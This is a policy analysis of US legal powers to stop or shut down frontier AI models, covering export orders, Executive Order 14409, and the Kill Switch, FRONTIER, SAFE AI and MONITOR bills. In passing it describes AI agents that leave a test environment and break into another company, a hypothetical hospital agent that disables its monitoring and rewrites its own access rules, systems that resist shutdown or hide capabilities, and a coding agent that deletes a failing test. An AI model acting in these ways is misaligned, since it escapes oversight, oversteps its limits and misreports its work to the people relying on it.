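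That incentive could do harm, because a president who blamed China in the first week to obtain more powers might not get China's help against uncontrolled agents in the second.

People arguing about acceleration also tend to confuse government use of AI with faster AI development. A rated order for rented chips would help the government but could interrupt a developer's training run. A president who wanted developers to move faster after a disaster could mostly leave them alone, which requires no emergency power.

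### What the law permits and what a president wants

A change in the law cannot explain why Commerce treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently. In June, Commerce took Anthropic's models offline over a jailbreak that had not led to any publicly known attack. In July, OpenAI's models attacked another company, and no similar order became public. Commerce could have made at least as strong a case against GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had evidence that the model could help break into real systems.

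The companies' conduct explains part of the difference. OpenAI had shut down the prototype itself, whereas officials said Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw its model. Trump's reluctance to restrict American developers also mattered. In May, he called off the signing of an AI security order because he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China (quoted in binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

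The version of the executive order that Trump signed on June 2 disclaims any authority to create licensing requirements for developing or distributing AI models, according to Alston & Bird (2026). Ten days later, Commerce imposed a license requirement on Anthropic's two best models. An executive order can't take away powers that Congress has given the executive branch.

Trump's preferences were not entirely consistent either. Three days after the June 2 order, he signed a memorandum to speed up the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies (Government Executive, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). Klare sees both documents as more cautious than Trump's earlier policy, although faster adoption is a stated aim of both (*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026). In August, Senate Democrats called the administration's approach "unpredictable"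 (Gioino, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, 2026), and the contrast between June and July supports their complaint.

A president who wanted to slow AI down would have the same statutes. In December, Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to pause advanced AI development, called AI a national emergency, but only a president can formally declare one (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Even a president's declaration would not stop a training run in an American data center. The president could use export letters against public models and ask developers to join a voluntary pause. If a developer refused and was training a model only for internal use, the president would probably have to rely on an allocation order, which might not survive in court.

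## Bills that would create a direct power to shut down AI systems

No current federal statute clearly lets the government order an American developer to stop running or training a dangerous model. Lawmakers have not agreed on a federal framework for AI, so state laws and general-purpose statutes govern it, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) points out that no law requires developers to be able to switch their models off either. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced on July 23, would create both the shutdown power and the requirement for developers. Three broader bills would also let the government block dangerous models.

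### The voluntary testing order of June 2

The Trump administration chose to have AI models tested without creating a power to block them. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides using a classified benchmark of hacking ability, so a model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking might not qualify.

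If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) describes this as up to a month before public release, but in the order's text the 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be earlier than the public release.

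An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days rather than 30. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that nobody knows what would happen if the 30 days ran out before officials had finished testing, or if they and the developer disagreed about a fix. The developer could apparently go ahead with the release, but it might hesitate because the order expressly preserves every agency's existing legal authority, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

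A White House official said the agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The administration had still not published the framework in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the voluntary framework and the export order together amount to a de facto licensing regime. That fairly describes the pressure on developers, but unlike a real license, this arrangement has no published conditions, so a developer that skips the tests knows only that it might get a letter.

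### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their consent.

The secretary could act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Any of these would count:

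- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

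The bill's examples of lost control include a system that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, changes its own safety restrictions or gets unauthorized access to its own model weights.

The bill covers companies that offer a powerful model to others through a hosted service or similar means and that, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The model must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop. At $3 per chip-hour, that would buy about 139 days on 10,000 chips. A laboratory that had trained such a model but sold nothing would not be covered, although CISA would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year.

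CISA would also have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off all its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. CISA would have to consider milder steps too, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version, and to consider whether any of these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

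An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model weights and the records of what the system did, notify users as far as practical, and confirm that it had complied. Officials could inspect its premises to check.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also seek review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Because the bill does not exempt these orders from the Administrative Procedure Act, the company could argue that an order was arbitrary, an argument that export law prevents.

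Violating an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order. The bill has no criminal penalties.

### A hospital system that rewrites its own rules

In a hypothetical case, a developer earns $4 billion a year from an AI agent that manages hospitals' computer networks. Officials learn that copies of the agent in 20 of the 400 hospitals that use it have changed their own access rules and disabled the monitoring software, but nobody has been hurt.

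This would meet the definition of lost control. After consulting the other two officials, the secretary could order the developer to suspend the agent in the 20 hospitals and move the other 380 to an earlier version. A complete shutdown would be harder to defend as proportionate while most hospitals were running normally.

If the order arrived at noon on Monday, the developer would have until noon on Wednesday to ask for reconsideration and might wait until the following Monday for an answer. If it defied the order for ten days, it could owe $200 million in fines, compared with about $110 million in revenue over the same period. The fines would deter a much larger company less, because a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $200 million in a day and a half.

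An export-control letter would work poorly here, because a hospital whose staff were all Americans could keep running the agent. The Kill Switch Act would let officials order the specific copies shut down without a dispute over what counts as an export. It could also cover an internal model at a company that already sells other large models. But the letter has two advantages for the government. Commerce can send one in response to a risk, without waiting for an incident, and executives who defy it may go to prison.

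### Why the bill fits the 2026 incidents badly

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the OpenAI intrusion in July and the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lieu's office complains that Commerce had to "awkwardly" use an export law to shut down Anthropic's models. But the bill would probably not have authorized that shutdown, because a jailbroken model is not pursuing a goal of its own and the jailbreak had caused no known harm.

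The July intrusion is a closer fit, but OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face, and the bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing." The draft is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, which may explain the problem. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs, but the bill does not define "other structured testing." Congress could fix this by excluding only incidents that stay inside the test environment.

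The bill would also do little about training, because the actions it lists concern models that are already running. The list is not exhaustive, so officials might try to use the bill to stop a training run. But the bill might not cover a half-trained model, which may not yet have used $100 million of computing power or caused any incident.

The bill is also too broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished is arguably pursuing a goal that nobody intended. An official who wanted to punish a developer could probably find a covered incident like this, and the developer would have to rely on the proportionality requirement for protection.

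### The emergency powers in three broader bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department. The table covers only these bills' emergency and blocking powers, alongside the Kill Switch Act.

| Bill | Power to block a release | Power to limit capability growth | When it would start | Status on December 5, 2026 |
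|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Only after an incident | None | Orders on enactment; rules on off switches within 90 days | Introduced in the House, July 23 |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Temporary halts to development in the July version, but no growth limits | Emergency orders apparently on enactment; most other duties later | Revised version, with no formal Republican co-leader |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes | Yes | Halting orders almost immediately; most other measures after 18 months | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer |
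| MONITOR Act | Yes, because every advanced model would need approval | No direct power | Probably once the new regulator can approve models | Introduced in the Senate, December 3 |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the most carefully limited emergency power. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that the model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

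A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, so using one after the other could stop a model for 135 days before Commerce had to make a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and willful violations would be crimes.

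The July version would also have made this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would have limited improvised orders like the one against Anthropic but not ruled them out, since Commerce could instead have said it was acting to keep technology from foreign military intelligence.

Officials would need information quickly to use such a power. The *FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 House bill, would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under the Kill Switch Act. Staffing could be a problem. An August essay on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, lists the jobs the bill would give a new under secretary, including licensing auditors, reviewing incident reports and advising on emergency orders.

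The SAFE AI Act would go further. Its sponsors promised "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. The center could require meaningful human oversight as well, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of these rules would not take effect until July 2028.

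Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, so officials could block a release by withholding approval instead of issuing an emergency order. This would be less useful against a model that a company never intended to release.

None of the four bills has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that the current Congress does not pass before it ends in early January. Democrats will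 control the new Congress, but Trump could still veto a bill.

### The case for a defined power

Days before Commerce's June letter, Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei wrote that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions," as Rozenshtein reports. Jack Clark, another co-founder, told the BBC that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal. Their support deserves some weight because Anthropic would have to obey such orders, although a company that size can afford compliance more easily than a small rival can.

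Rozenshtein argues that if the federal government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process. A clear statute would also make orders easier to obey, because a company's lawyers would not have to spend the first day of a crisis deciding whether an old law about exports or electricity applied.

Requiring companies to build an off switch may be even more valuable than giving the government the power to order its use. Companies could not build a working shutdown system within hours of an emergency order, and those that had practiced using one would probably shut down less than they would in a panic.

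### The case against it

Critics can point to the Trump administration's record as a reason not to give it more power. According to Rozenshtein, Hegseth celebrated the June order by saying that events kept proving the Pentagon right to expel Anthropic. The Brennan Center warns that Trump's friends could intervene when regulators make demands, and that developers, some of which have donated to him or his projects, can plead their case directly. A statute with evidence requirements and quick hearings would make favoritism easier to challenge. But the Kill Switch Act would leave the power to send export letters in place, so an official who could not meet the Act's conditions could still send a letter.

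Officials could also make honest mistakes. CISA, which would administer the Kill Switch Act, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials by June, according to the Brennan Center. If it misread an incident and shut down a model that hospitals relied on, patients could suffer before the company's appeal was decided. Time limits and gradual measures reduce this danger, but CISA would still need people who understand the system.

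The White House has objected to model oversight as overreach with "chilling effects on free speech and innovation," in a statement quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. Trump worries about losing ground to China, where an American shutdown order would have no force. This objection is stronger against the SAFE AI Act's growth limits, which could slow every leading American developer for years, than against a 90-day halt on one model. Supporters reply that control makes faster progress possible. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the Kill Switch Act, says that "brakes are the reason cars go fast." His claim is plausible for customers such as hospitals, but no one has tested it yet.

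Opponents can also argue, as Trump did in September, that the government already has enough power. In 2024 LawAI called some existing authorities "shovel-ready," and the June export order worked within hours. But that order involved models meant for customers and a company that chose not to fight it. If a developer refused to shut down a dangerous model that only its American employees used, officials would still have to rely on a broad reading of a law written for another purpose.
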